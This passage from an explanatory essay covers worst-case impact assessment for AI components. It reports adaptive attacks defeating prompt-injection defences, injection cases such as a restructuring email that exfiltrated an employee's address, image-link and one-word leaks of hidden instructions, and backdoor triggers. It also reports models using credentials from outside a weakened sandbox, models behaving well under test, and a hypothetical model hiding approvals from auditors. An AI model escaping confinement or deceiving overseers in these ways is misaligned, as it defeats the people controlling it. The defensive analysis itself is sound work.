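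The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose that 1 percent of installations always fall for a particular message and the other 99 percent never do. An attacker who sends that message to one installation 500 times still has only a 1 percent chance. In practice, attackers vary their messages. Touzet and colleagues note that an attacker trying to get past a phishing detector learns from the first 100 failures when making the 101st attempt. A model that treats the attempts as independent and identical will then underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, so 99.3 percent could even be too low.

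Analysts can normally check probabilistic risk estimates against what happened. Insurers, for instance, compare their flood models with flood records. But Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes described by AI risk models have not occurred, and that near misses are poorly documented. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether an AI system was involved in an attack.

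Many analysts therefore ask experts for estimates. Few people know both AI and a field such as hospital security, so some researchers have tried using language models in their place. Jackson and colleagues find some of the results promising but worry that the method is circular, because the estimates come from the same technology that the analyst is trying to assess.

### The case for using probabilities anyway

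An estimate can be useful without being accurate. Two analysts might disagree by a factor of ten about the damage a system will cause in a year and still agree about which of three safeguards would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement may matter more for decisions than estimating the absolute amount of damage correctly.

A worst-case assessment often can't produce such a ranking. Suppose the company keeps Design A, $p$ is 10 percent, and a new filter would stop nine out of ten attacks. The filter reduces the expected loss from 100,000 euros a year to 10,000, but the worst case is still 1,000,000 euros. A manager who looked only at the worst case would have no reason to install the filter, though it would be foolish not to if it cost 5,000 euros.

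Critics have gone further and argued that thinking about worst cases makes decisions worse. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objected to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. His main complaint was that people who do this consider "only half of the cost-benefit equation", because they look at what could go wrong and ignore what they give up to prevent it. For example, someone can avoid plane crashes by never flying, but they give up the trips they would have taken. Choosing the 400,000 version of Design B without looking at the price is a milder case of the same mistake, and I can see no good defence of it.

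Schneier also said that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear plant could melt down, but without it, society could run short of power and collapse. *The Paralyzing Principle*, a Cato Institute article, similarly argues that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. The problem arises in software too. A hospital that stops an agent from ordering drugs prevents a malicious order, but might delay an urgent one. The answer is to work out the worst case for both options in the same way and compare them. Designers can easily fail to do this because lists of assumed failures tend to include attacks but omit the harm from a missing feature.

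He also objected that worst-case thinkers demand proof that the disaster is impossible. Nobody can prove that a reactor will never melt down, but a designer can often show that an agent without credentials for the payroll database cannot change anyone's salary directly, provided that the ordinary code checking the credentials works. His charge that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" is also weaker here, because the designer starts from a list of permissions that anyone can check.

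Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues more carefully in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but that it becomes attractive under certain conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then support eliminating them anyway. His earlier book *Laws of Fear* gives maximin a separate role when the outcomes are extremely bad and nobody can assign probabilities to them.

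An AI component under attack often meets the condition that probabilities are unavailable, but whether the outcome is extremely bad depends on the system. Sunstein's argument therefore supports worst-case reasoning much more for an agent that controls a hospital's drug orders than for one that books meeting rooms. He still considers the question open. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), an essay on decisions where probabilities are unavailable, he describes the final paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

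Much of this criticism applies to maximin rather than to worst-case impact assessment itself. A designer who changes a system until the worst outcome is tolerable then stops, and does not keep paying to make it smaller. If the company could comfortably absorb a loss of 1,000,000 euros, Design A would already pass. But the critics are right that somebody has to decide what is tolerable, and that the price of protection should affect that decision.

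### Attempts to adapt PRA to AI

Companies also have a legal reason to consider likelihood. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A worst-case assessment supplies only the severity. The definition does not specify how to combine the two or require a number for either. Jackson and colleagues add that, under the Act's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should use "state of the art" risk modelling, but the code does not define the term.

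Wisakanto and colleagues deal with the shortage of data by using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, in place of exact probabilities. The assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it is able to affect, looking for hazards that come from the system doing something well and from the system doing it badly. The assessor then traces each hazard to a harm in society and records the assumptions along the way. According to Touzet and colleagues' summary, severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood has nine. The suggested formula for likelihood is

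$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

A band shows the uncertainty in an estimate better than a figure such as 3.7 percent, and is sometimes precise enough for a decision. If the team choosing between Designs A and B put $p$ in a band from 1 to 10 percent, it could reject the 400,000 version of B but could not choose between A and the 20,000 version. The formula also multiplies errors, so if each of its three factors could be ten times too low, the result could be a thousand times too low.

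Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, concentrate on what happens after a failure. They write the expected loss from one decision as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times \mathbb{E}[S \mid H]$$

Here $P(F)$ is the probability that the system fails, $P(H \mid F, A)$ is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level $A$, and $\mathbb{E}[S \mid H]$ is the average severity of the harm. They argue that companies put too much effort into making models accurate and too little into stopping failures from causing harm.

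Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. They assume that 3 percent of decisions involve a failure and that a harmful failure costs 50,000 dollars. With almost full automation, 85 percent of failures go through, and the expected loss is 1,275,000 dollars a month. Human reviewers reduce that share to 15 percent and the loss to 225,000 dollars, so they save far more than the 100,000 dollars a month they cost. Srivastava and Sah made up all these inputs to illustrate the method, and they leave testing it on real incidents to future work.

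Their other example shows how easily such a formula can mislead. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes, after a configuration error reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah estimate that the firm could have lost at most 500 million and that a failure had a 0.9 chance of causing harm. They then solve for $P(F)$ and get about 0.98 for each deployment of new software. But this treats the loss on one day as the average loss over all deployments. If the figure were right, almost every deployment at Knight would have failed, and the firm would have gone out of business long before 2012.

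The formula also assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah accept that this may be false, since a firm that trusts automation might test less. The assumption may also fail because attackers have more reason to target a system whose output nobody reviews.

The formula still shows how the two methods are related. A worst-case assessment sets $P(F)$ to 1 and replaces the average severity with the maximum. The lender's reviewers reduce the expected loss by 82 percent, but the most expensive mistake may be one of the 15 percent that they miss, so the worst case does not change. A hard limit on the size of each loan would lower the worst case.

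### Combining the two methods

Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic safety analysis, the approach behind design-basis events. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has to show that its plane can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, goes furthest by not accepting probabilistic assessments as evidence, because nobody can verify them.

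They recommend the same mixture for AI, with deterministic proof for the most severe risks and probabilities for the rest. They admit that such proof is not currently available for advanced models, because developers cannot list everything a general-purpose model might do and a model may find ways around a rule. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. A designer of ordinary software does not have to wait for that research, because the proof can be about a deterministic safeguard around the model, such as a payment service's limit of 500 euros per transfer.

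One way to combine the methods is to set a limit $L$ on the worst case and then choose the cheapest design, on average, that respects it:

$$\min_d \; \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(d)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(d) \le L$$

Suppose the company has 500,000 euros in reserve and Design B costs 400,000 a year. Design A breaks the limit, but the company should look for a third design before accepting B. Suppose Design C costs 60,000 euros a year in lost function and loses 200,000 if an attack succeeds. At a $p$ of 5 percent, C costs 70,000 euros a year on average and B costs 400,500. Both respect the limit, so the company should choose C. It needed the probability only to compare designs whose worst case it could survive, so a bad estimate would waste money but not put the company out of business.

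Banks use conditional value at risk, a measure that lies between the average and the maximum loss. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent of years. If $p$ is 1 percent, an attack succeeds in a fifth of those years, so the conditional value at risk is 200,000 euros for Design A, 22,000 for the cheap version of B and 402,000 for the expensive version. The company would choose B when protection is cheap and A when it is expensive, which seems right. The drawback is that the company has to know $p$ to calculate the measure.

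Other methods need only a range of plausible probabilities. Legal Planet (2022), an environmental law blog, mentions several, including α-maxmin and safe minimum standards. In α-maxmin, the analyst takes the best and worst expected results across that range and gives a weight α to the worst. With $p$ between 0.5 and 20 percent, the cheap version of B beats A if α is above about 8 percent, and the expensive version loses to A whatever α is. A safe minimum standard is more like the limit $L$, except that people may break it if the cost of respecting it is unacceptable.

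A designer can also keep the event tree and change only the branches that depend on the AI component. In the email example, the chance that the filter misses an attack and the chance that the model obeys it both become 1, assuming the filter is also a trained model. The employee still approves 25 percent of the bad messages, so the 100 malicious emails now cause 25 leaks a year instead of one every two years. The approval step looked adequate in the original tree mainly because the filter and the model stopped most attacks before the employee saw them. The estimate of 25 may be too low, since an attacker who controls the model can also make the messages look routine to the employee.

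## How badly should an AI component be assumed to fail?

To choose the failures in the set $F$ for an AI component, the designer needs a fault model, a stated assumption about how the component may misbehave. From mildest to harshest, the designer can assume that the component stops, that it makes random errors, that every copy of it makes the same error, that an outsider chooses its output, or that it pursues a wrong goal with its full competence. Each assumption allows everything the milder ones allow and adds something worse.

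For example, an insurer's model might read 10,000 claims a month and send a payment program the amount to pay on each. The payment program is ordinary code and rejects any amount above 2,000 euros. Correct payments average 500 euros.

### Stopping and random errors

If an insurer's model stops, customers wait for their money until staff take over. That is a nuisance, but a stoppage could be deadly in a hospital that relies on a model to sort emergency calls. Stopping is the right worst case to assume where ordinary code can verify every answer. For instance, a proof checker rejects an invalid proof whatever model wrote it, so the worst the model can do is fail to produce a valid one.

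If the model is assumed to make random errors, the assessment must also count wrong answers that get through. Suppose the model misreads 1 percent of claims, and each error is independent of the others, so that about 100 payments a month are wrong. Each can be wrong by at most 2,000 euros, so the total cost is at most about 200,000 euros a month, and probably far less because some errors favour the insurer. Assuming random errors is reasonable for a model that transcribes clearly written numbers for a statistical total, where nobody gains from a wrong digit and the errors mostly cancel.

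Random failure describes hardware better than software, since a design error in software recurs until someone corrects it. For this reason, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers fault trees and similar hardware techniques unsuitable for AI. Language models are a partial exception because developers usually have them pick tokens partly at random, so a model may give different answers when it reads the same claim form twice. A second reading may correct an unlucky answer, but not a misunderstanding of the form.

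### The same error in every copy

Now suppose the insurer introduces a new form, and the model mistakes the maximum payout printed at the top for the amount claimed. If 3,000 claims arrive on that form, the insurer pays out 6 million euros when it owes about 1.5 million. This is a common-cause failure, and it is the right assumption for any organisation that uses one model for thousands of similar decisions, even without an attacker.

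The insurer might have several models read each claim and pay whatever amount most of them agree on. Whether this helps depends on how far their errors coincide. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is right and $\rho$ the average correlation between models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of $N$ models that are right as

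$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so a large panel of models that are usually right will almost always produce a correct majority. If $\rho$ is 0.5, fifteen models have the same variance as about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of models does better than two independent ones. If the models are perfectly correlated, even an unlimited number gains nothing over one, according to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026).

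Real models are closer to that extreme than a designer would like. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those answering a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Giving weak models an equal vote may explain some of the shortfall, but they would have mattered much less if the models' errors had been independent.

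Buying the second model from another supplier helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or a base architecture. It also found higher correlation between accurate models, so using another supplier may help less as models improve.

### An outsider chooses the output

A claimant who hides instructions in a claim might get the model to approve 2,000 euros for a broken umbrella. For the designer, assuming adversarial control means assuming that this works and that the attacker will also use whatever else the model can do. If the model can look up other customers' medical records, the worst case includes exposure of those records.

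This is the right assumption for any component that reads content from people its owner does not trust. It can also be right for a component that reads no such content. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Testers cannot feasibly try every possible trigger.

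Computer scientists call this kind of failure a Byzantine fault. A component with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different parts of the system. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the name in 1982, in a paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. If there are a commander and two other generals, and one general hears "attack" from the commander while the other claims the commander said "retreat", the first general can't tell who is lying. With unsigned messages, at least $3f+1$ generals are needed to reach agreement despite $f$ traitors. If a trustworthy program collects the votes, $2f+1$ are enough, because the honest generals then outnumber the traitors.

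Both results require a limit on $f$. Aircraft engineers can argue for one because the hardware in separate flight computers rarely fails at the same time. The insurer can't if it runs three copies of the same model, because all three receive the same claim, and text that controls one copy will probably control the others. In that case $f$ is 3. Adding 300 more copies raises $f$ to 303, and a correct count of the votes would still be unanimous in favor of paying for the umbrella.

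### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Assuming that an attacker controls the AI component would be too harsh if some defence reliably kept attackers out. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules). The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

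For most of the defences, the developers had originally reported that attackers succeeded at rates near zero. But they had typically tested against a fixed collection of known attacks, or an automated search not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues kept the original test procedures but used attackers that could see how each attempt had gone, revise it and try again. Some of these attackers were automated, and others were people, including more than 500 who joined an online contest.

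| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate once attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around the untrusted text | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| A separate model that detects attacks | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| A hidden check that attackers are assumed not to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

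Known attacks had succeeded only about 1 percent of the time against two of the defences that add instructions, and 2 percent against one that trains the model. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69 percent and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all.

These rates are a poor basis for estimating next year's losses because they don't measure how often ordinary criminals will get through. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they knew exactly how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether each defence could fail, leaving aside how hard it was to break, and they accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. The results are still a good reason not to count such a defence as a barrier in a worst-case assessment.

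### Do better models justify a milder assumption?

The models have improved a great deal since then. Developers publish test results in the system cards that accompany new models, and several 2026 cards include results for prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the July card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the card's figures for other models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report newer figures from Gray Swan's own tracker.

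| Model | Attacks succeeding within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier, from the system card |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Schneier, from the system card |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier, from the system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier, from the system card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica, from the tracker |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg, from the tracker |
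| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica, from the tracker |

The card and the tracker may use different attacks, so small differences between their results mean little. OpenAI uses its own measure. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol 99.99 percent robust against direct injections and 97.13 percent robust against indirect ones, which arrive in documents and other outside content.

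Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. One could easily go on to argue that assuming full adversarial control is out of date, and that an agent with a good enough model can safely have broader permissions. The progress behind this argument is real. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Critics also cannot dismiss the newer results as tests against a fixed list of attacks, because Anthropic has been using an attacker that adapts, according to VentureBeat.

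A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks and the setting that someone tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's approval. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this particular agent, and it worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time. His sample was small, but a system designed on the assumption that attacks never succeed would already have failed.

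Where a model is deployed matters about as much as which model it is. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's safeguards on. An update can also make a model less robust. On OpenAI's test of known attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, below the 0.998 of the earlier GPT-5.4-thinking, according to VentureBeat. And a company that switches to a cheap open model could see its failure rate rise from 2 percent to 94 percent without changing its own code.

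Training a model on more attacks is not guaranteed to make it safer, either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the attacks found by each of two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 working attacks fell for new attacks in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on 4,282. The researchers think many of the 7,132 were rewordings of the same few tricks. The test was small and used tasks chosen for their weakness, though the pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers' own method did much better, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to 10 percent of the 40 tasks.

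OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, and that the company trained an automated attacker to find further weaknesses. Once models score near the maximum on a test, another high score provides little new evidence of their robustness.

Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible but that developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases. That seems right. The rate at which attacks succeed should therefore affect which model a company buys and how many incidents it expects, but not how much an agent may do if losing control of it would be intolerable. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends a similar approach, in which impact determines which risks get attention and likelihood determines the response, such as whether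 people can handle incidents by hand or need automated controls.

### A wrong goal, pursued competently

The harshest assumption is that the component itself, without any attacker, uses all its capabilities to work towards something its owner does not want. Suppose the insurer's developers reward the model for closing claims without complaints. It could learn to approve every claim, and to word its notes so that auditors find nothing to query. Here the developers specified the wrong goal. Khlaaf points out that a system can do harm while meeting its specification, so showing that it does what its developers intended does not show that it is safe.

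For any single output, assuming that the component has a wrong goal adds nothing to assuming adversarial control, since an attacker who chooses the output can already choose the most harmful one. But a component with a wrong goal has more opportunity to do harm than an outsider, who has to get a message in and may know little about the company. The component is already inside, has seen every document the company gave it, and may behave well whenever it appears to be under test. Keeping untrusted content out does not help against it. A design that tolerates adversarial control will also tolerate a wrong goal only if the assessment assumes that the attacker can act at any time, through every copy of the component, with everything the component knows.

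This assumption is right for an agent that works for days with broad access and little review, especially one that writes the software meant to restrain it. For an agent that can only book meeting rooms, the same assumption adds almost no work to the assessment, because the worst outcome is still only mixed-up bookings. Developers take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The change is a judgement about uncertainty, and the estimate is still low, but it rose as the models became more capable.

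### Does a worst case have a floor?

An old complaint about worst-case assessment is that the speculation has no end, and this is harder to answer if the component is assumed to be clever and hostile. An assessor could suppose that the insurer's model empties the account, blackmails the directors and starts a war. If the assessment of every design ends in catastrophe, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

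The answer is to limit the story by what the component can reach and how long it has. For losses of money, a simple bound is

$$W \le \min(S,\; r\,T)$$

where $S$ is the total amount within reach, $r$ is the fastest rate of loss that ordinary code allows, and $T$ is the time until someone notices and stops it. Suppose the payment program can make 20 payments a minute, so $r$ is 40,000 euros a minute, and the account holds 3 million. An attacker could empty it in 75 minutes. If staff look at the payments once a day, the worst case is therefore the full 3 million. If ordinary code suspends all payments within ten minutes of an unusual surge, a fast theft can take at most 400,000. An attacker who knows about the alarm will steal more slowly, so the designer also has to calculate how much could disappear below the alarm's threshold before the next audit.

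The time limit counts only if the component cannot interfere with detection. The patching agent that could delete firewall logs might have kept anyone from noticing a failure for months. Quick detection also doesn't help much with secrets, because an attacker can copy a customer database in minutes and nobody can undo the leak. The worst case for a leak is that everything the component can read and send out gets exposed.

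Resources limit $r$. An agent that is allowed to rent servers or start more agents can do many times as much in an hour as one with a fixed budget and one running copy. The designer should therefore count the ability to obtain resources as a permission.

The assessment also needs to state what kind of attacker it assumes. Microsoft suggests asking who the attacker is, what they want and how the system could help them. The insurer might assume an outsider who can submit any number of claims, knows how the system works and has a month to experiment, but has no staff account and cannot break encryption. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptographers work this way when they prove that a scheme withstands every attacker with a stated amount of computing power. Unlike the "credible" accidents of reactor licensing, this limit depends on what the attacker can do rather than on how likely the attack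 seems.

The statement can still be wrong, for example if a claims clerk joins the attack. The insurer would then need a second assessment that assumes a stronger attacker. A thief with a stolen staff password may also have no need to attack the model. The National Academies warn that ordinary threats, such as software vulnerabilities and malicious insiders, frequently outweigh attacks aimed at the AI.

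### Permissions nobody meant to grant

All of these bounds depend on knowing what the component can do, and the list in the design documents may be too short. For example, an agent might be assigned to run software tests on a company server where an administrator once left a password for the customer database in a file. The design documents would list only running tests, but the agent could delete every customer record if it found the file.

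A weak component might never find a way out of its sandbox, the environment meant to confine it, but a capable one may well look for one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

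The fall in how often the models took a way out is encouraging, but the newest model may have been no less able to find one. Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in another of Anthropic's tests. It more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. Models have already got out of test environments by accident in 2026 and reached other organisations' systems.

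A designer who assumes the AI component is fully competent has to count anything it could do from where it runs as a permission, whether or not anyone intended it. That includes using passwords left in files, open network connections and published vulnerabilities that haven't been patched. Any search will miss some of these, so the safest precaution is to keep the customer database, and any password that opens it, off the machines the component can reach.

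## How is an assessment carried out, step by step?

Once the designer has decided how badly the AI component may fail, most of the remaining work is careful listing and counting. The designer:

1. draws the system's components and the data that flows between them
2. lists the sources, where untrusted content enters, and the sinks, which are operations that do harm if misused
3. lists the permissions each component really has
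4. replaces one component with an attacker
5. works out every state the attacker could bring the system into
6. rates each state by how severe it is and whether anyone could undo it
7. compares the worst state with what the owner can tolerate
8. changes the design if the worst state is too bad, and starts again.

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' emails. It can look up customer records, send emails and issue refunds. The shop holds 40,000 records. A query can return up to 100 of them, an email can contain up to 100, and a refund can be at most 500 euros. Ordinary code limits the assistant to 60 tool calls a minute, and the shop expects to notice misuse after 30 minutes.

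### Sources and sinks

Ordinary threat modelling also starts with a diagram. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on securing AI systems, marks where data crosses from a less trusted zone into a more trusted one. In one diagram, the user's browser is in the low-trust zone, and the database and model are in the high-trust zone, where the analyst can assume that processes work as intended.

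A worst-case assessment has to draw that line differently, putting the shop's assistant in the same zone as the strangers whose emails it reads. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, treats any model exposed to text from a possible attacker as that attacker's agent. A model that reads several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted source, and so does a second model that reads the first one's output. The designer can therefore follow the arrows on the diagram from each untrusted source and mark every component its content reaches.

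The shop's obvious sources are the body, subject line and attachments of an email. The customer records are also a source, because customers type their own names and delivery instructions into them.

The obvious sinks are sending emails and issuing refunds. Looking up a record is harmless by itself, but not if the assistant can then send the record to someone. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* mentions a lookup agent that a prompt could trick into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a real attack of this kind, which outside researchers reported. An email about a staff restructuring asked ChatGPT to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. The source was the email, and the sink was the web request that would send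 out the employee's details.

Some sinks are easy to miss. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that an agent able to display formatted text might include a malicious image link. If the link contains a customer's phone number, the reader's software sends that number to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

A model restricted to one-word answers can still leak a secret. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) describes a model that rates jokes and may answer only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker submits a joke that tells the model to answer "funny" if the first word of its hidden instructions starts with a letter from A to M. Each answer to a question like this halves the possible letters, so five answers identify a letter, and eighty would reveal a sixteen-letter password. The model may get some answers wrong, but the attacker can repeat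 the questions.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a useful check on the finished list. An auditor starts from a tool call and traces back to the content that influenced it and forward to its effects. The method is for examining what an agent has already done, but a designer can trace the same paths on a diagram before anyone builds the agent.

### Permissions the assistant really has

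The shop's design document might state that the assistant looks up the customer who wrote the email. If the assistant's database login can fetch any customer's record, the list of permissions has to include access to all of them. *SoK* cites a measure of an agent's scope based on the authority the agent perceives itself to have over the resources in its context window. This measure could understate the worst case, since the login works even if the context window doesn't mention it.

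The limits need checking as well. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents that get stuck in endless loops, assumes that iteration limits, retry caps and timeouts may be missing, disabled, or applied to only part of the loop. The shop's limit of 60 calls a minute might count new requests but not retries. If the assistant could make 600 calls a minute, it could issue 9 million euros in refunds in half an hour, or empty the shop's account if it held less. The rest of this example assumes that the limit works.

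### Putting an attacker in the assistant's place

The designer now replaces the assistant on the diagram with an attacker and assumes that the code around it still works. Brauchler calls this treating models as threat actors.

In 30 minutes the attacker can make $60 \times 30 = 1{,}800$ calls. If all of them are refunds, the shop loses $1{,}800 \times 500 = 900{,}000$ euros.

The attacker could also steal the customer database. Reading 40,000 records takes 400 queries, and sending them out takes 400 emails. That leaves 1,000 calls for refunds, which cost the shop another 500,000 euros.

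Which outcome is worse depends on what a leaked record costs the shop. Let $v$ be that cost in euros, and let $k$ be the number of batches of 100 records that the attacker copies. Each batch takes two calls, so the total loss is

$$100kv + 500(1{,}800 - 2k) = 900{,}000 + k(100v - 1{,}000)$$

If $v$ is below 10, each copied batch costs the shop less than the two refunds it replaces, and the worst case is 900,000 euros in refunds. If $v$ is above 10, the worst case is that the attacker copies all 400 batches, which would cost the shop 2.5 million euros at 50 euros per record.

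The designer also has to identify which of these losses the shop could reverse. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) points out that tool actions often cannot be undone, unlike a wrong answer on a screen. The shop's bank might recover some of the refunds, but nobody can make 40,000 stolen addresses private again. An owner might therefore rate the leak as worse even if the estimated cost per record is low.

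If the shop noticed the attack after 15 minutes, the most it could lose in refunds would fall by half, to 450,000 euros. Copying the database takes only 13 minutes and 20 seconds, so the attacker would still get all of it. Even if the shop noticed after five minutes, the attacker could already have copied 15,000 records.

Suppose the owner can absorb a loss of 10,000 euros in one incident and will not accept any leak of a customer's record to a stranger. The assistant meets neither limit. It is best to write such limits down before calculating anything, because afterwards people are tempted to choose limits that the existing design meets.

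### The procedure as a graph search

The shop's calculation was simple enough to do by hand. For a larger system, the designer can treat the assessment as a search through a graph. Each node is a state of the system, such as "200 records copied and three refunds paid", and each edge is an action that takes the system from one state to another.

Security researchers call this an attack graph. The 2013 survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* traces the term to Phillips and Swiler's 1998 paper, *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. They said their method could analyse the risk to one asset or examine everything that might follow a successful attack. The second use is close to a worst-case impact assessment.

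Let $\text{Reach}(d, f)$ be the set of states that design $d$ can enter once failure $f$ has happened. The harm from that failure is the severity of the worst of these states, so the worst-case impact of the design is

$$W(d) = \max_{f \in F} \; \max_{s \in \text{Reach}(d, f)} \text{severity}(s)$$

For a single failure, a program can find the worst state like this:

```
worst_state(design, failed_component, calls):
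    start    = the system before the attack, with all calls left
    seen     = {start}
    to_visit = [start]
    worst    = start

    while to_visit is not empty:
        state = take one state from to_visit
        if severity(state) > severity(worst):
            worst = state
        for each action the design lets failed_component take in state:
            new = the state after that action
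            if new is not in seen:
                add new to seen and to to_visit

    return worst
```

The designer runs the program once for each failure on the list and keeps the worst result. The program needs a single scale of severity to compare results. If the owner refuses to put a price on a leaked record, the program has to keep two results, the most money lost and the most records leaked, and the owner compares each with a separate limit.

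Loops in the graph cause no problems for a worst-case search, because the program never visits the same state twice and needs to find only one path to a target. They do make it harder to calculate the probability of reaching the target. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on securing networks, points out that this calculation must consider every path, and that a graph with loops may have infinitely many.

The main difficulty is the number of states. If the shop counts only the batches read, the batches sent and the refunds paid, there are about 113 million states within 1,800 calls, which a computer can search. But if each state also records which of the 400 batches the attacker has copied, there are more than $2^{400}$ states, and no computer could visit them all. The shop can safely ignore which batches were copied if all its records are equally sensitive, but not if a few of them belong to people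 in hiding.

Jha, Sheyner and Wing tackled this problem in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* with a model checker, a program that tests whether a formal model of a system can ever break a given rule. The checker represents large sets of states without listing each one. It also works backwards from the outcome the analyst wants to prevent, so it never explores vulnerabilities unrelated to that outcome. The drawback for a worst-case assessment is that the analyst has to name the bad outcome first.

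Even with this method, small networks were hard to analyze. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik cite a test with five computers and eight kinds of attack step that reportedly took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. They proposed a shortcut that would need at most 229 nodes for the same problem.

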